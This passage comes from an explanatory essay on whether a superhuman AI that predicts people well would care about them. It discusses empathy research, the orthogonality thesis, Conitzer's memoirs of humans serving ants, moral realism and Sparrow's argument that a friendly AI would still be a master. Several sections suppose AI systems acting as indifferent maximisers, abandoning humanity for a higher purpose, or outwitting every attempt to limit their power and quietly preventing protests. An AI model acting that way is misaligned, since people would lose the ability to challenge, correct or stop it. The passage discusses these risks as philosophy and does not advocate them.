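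Human empathy also depends on who is suffering. Millidge describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first responded with empathy to people on both sides, then more strongly to their own side and less to the other. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives a milder example from a strategy game. After a sudden comeback, the commenter vividly imagines the opponent's dismay and chuckles, and doubts that imagining it more accurately would make any difference.

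People can also avoid empathy by not thinking about suffering. A commenter on Millidge's essay likes burgers and so prefers not to think about how they are made. An AI that has to represent the teacher's distress to predict her behavior couldn't avoid empathy this way. If it had some concern for her, constantly predicting her behavior might keep that concern active.

### Understanding a life from the inside

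*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) argues that a superintelligence will reliably benefit people only if it knows "from the inside" how it feels to fail at a goal, to enjoy or suffer an experience, or to have a relationship go wrong.

Someone who has never felt pain can still fetch a teacher an aspirin, so an agent can sometimes help without knowing firsthand what the other person feels. Whether the teacher should forgive her brother is harder to judge, because the answer depends partly on what the relationship means to her. An AI might still advise her well if it could predict how she would feel ten years after each choice. But it would also need a way to judge which future was better for her, and predicting what she would say about them may not be enough.

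Even if the essay is right, it shows only that a reliably benevolent AI needs inside understanding, not that an AI with this understanding will be benevolent.

### The case for indifference

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. If so, a superhuman AI could want only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could predict everything a person would do and use those predictions only to get more wire.

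The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs and desires are different kinds of thing. An agent that learns about the world learns how to get what it wants, but not what to want. When Yudkowsky listed the parts of the argument for AI risk and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which he rejected, Caplan (2016) accepted the claim that AIs are "not automatically nice". Yudkowsky also argued that an AI could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

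The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. If it is true, an intelligent AI won't necessarily care about others, but that doesn't establish how likely an indifferent AI is. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random from all the possible ones, and they train it largely on human writing.

People who argue that indifference is likely, not just possible, often point to how humans treat simpler animals. Most people believe that pigs can suffer, and most eat meat anyway. Millidge reports that people feel less empathy for species more distantly related to humans, and an AI isn't biologically related to us at all.

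The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can harm a less intelligent one on a huge scale while knowing that the other suffers. But people eat pigs because they like pork, not because they find pigs predictable, and an AI might want nothing that requires hurting people. People also know very little about what it is like to be a pig, whereas the machine knows a great deal about the teacher. Sutskever takes some hope from the same comparison because people feel some empathy for animals, even if it isn't enough.

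### Humans who serve ants

An AI that wanted to serve people might still find it hard to know what serving them means. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer illustrates this by imagining that ants had somehow made humans work for them. He writes seven short memoirs by such humans, who each try to do what ants want in terms that ants could understand.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters. The humans never study disease, because ants have no concept of it, so they can't help when the colonies start to die. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed huge numbers of anteaters and release them there. The anteaters eat some of the ants before the humans kill the anteaters.

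Other memoirs describe rules that are safer but prevent humans from helping much. Humans who may only give ants information can tell them where a predator is, but can't explain a fungus. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognise can steer infected ants away from the colony, but can't develop a medicine. In the sixth memoir, humans may do anything except change the anthill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is.

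The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and it has decided that some would probably want to travel close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying on its own idea of what is good for them.

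Better prediction wouldn't solve the council's problem. The humans could predict every step an ant would take and still not know whether it would want to go into space. Similarly, an AI that accurately predicts which of two jobs the teacher would choose might still not know what she would want if it offered her choices she can't understand.

The teacher has an important advantage over the ants because the AI can explain things to her. Conitzer accepts that people might be able to weigh in on an AI's decisions if it were only somewhat more intelligent than they are, or if nothing important were permanently beyond human understanding, but he isn't confident that either condition will hold. He points out that even physicists have made little progress in understanding quantum mechanics intuitively, a century after its discovery.

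### Whether a superintelligence would discover that people matter

Conitzer thinks whether a superhuman AI would care about others depends partly on whether moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, is true. If it is, an AI that understands everything better than people do would probably understand morality better too. It might discover that the teacher's suffering matters, just as it might discover a new law of physics.

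The AI would also have to act on what it had discovered. According to the Oxford University Press essay, Kantians expect greater knowledge to change rational beings' desires until they eventually agree. Humeans say an AI could know it was doing wrong and not care. The case of the bakers who took extra chocolate chips after deciding that a smaller share would be fair suggests that humans, at least, don't always do what they think is right. Conitzer suggests that developers might only need to push an AI toward doing right, and could leave it to find out what that involves.

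However, an AI could predict people well without understanding morality. It could predict what every person on Earth would say about whether lying is wrong and still not know who was right. So even if moral understanding leads to concern for others, an AI that is superhuman only at predicting people may not have that concern.

If an AI discovered the moral truth, that might not save people either. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that learns it should let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. The Oxford University Press essay imagines AIs that people have made friendly, but that reluctantly abandon humans after discovering a higher purpose to which humans are irrelevant. A moral realist who is sure that suffering matters can reply that no correct morality would ignore the teacher's suffering. But her interests might still be outweighed by something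 the AI rightly thought more important.

### Which human findings could apply to an AI

Some findings about humans don't depend much on human motives. Skilled bullies and swindlers show that an agent can understand others' feelings without caring about them, and this doesn't seem to require a human brain. Clinicians felt less empathy for patients whose symptoms had a biological explanation. An AI whose model of the teacher contained only hormones and nerve signals could also miss what was troubling her.

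Other findings are less likely to apply to superhuman AI because they depend on human motives. These include the loss of concern in people who try to stay objective, the fear of others' greed that made the fishers and bakers take too much, and the link between caring about someone and making the effort to understand them.

An AI trained on human writing might still pick up some of these habits by imitation. It could write more coldly about a patient with a brain disorder because people do, without fearing him. Researchers would have to test whether such a habit affected how it treated the patient.

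### Care from a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned that if computers ever took control, people would survive only at their "sufferance" and might, with luck, become pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if a superhuman AI cared about people and treated them kindly.

He bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to consider the other's interests. A dog whose owner lets it run anywhere in the house is still unfree, because the owner could shut it in the kitchen at any time.

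Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI would be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He is answering the objection that such an AI wouldn't be arbitrary, since it would interfere only for people's benefit and might first ask what they wanted. In his view, a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People couldn't do this to a superintelligence that could outwit every attempt to limit its power. He adds that they would probably work hard to please it, as employees do with a boss who can make their lives miserable.

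Predictive power makes this problem worse. A machine that foresees every protest can prevent each one without hurting anybody, by changing a train timetable or sending a well-timed message. And the off-switch game suggests that even a caring machine gains little by asking people what they want if it already knows.

Some designers hope to guarantee that an AI will never want to act against human interests. Sparrow grants that such a guarantee strains our ordinary ideas of freedom, but holds that people would still be unfree if the AI could harm them whenever it wanted to. By this standard, a machine that left both of the teacher's job offers alone out of respect for her right to choose would still dominate her, because it could have intercepted them. To be free in Sparrow's sense, she would need some power to stop it. Sutskever also says it would help if someone could cap the power of the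 strongest AI systems, though he isn't sure how.

Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Someone who values freedom less could disagree. For example, a woman whose child is dying might gladly accept a master who could cure him. Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks they should recognise that they would be giving up their freedom, however well the AI looked after them.
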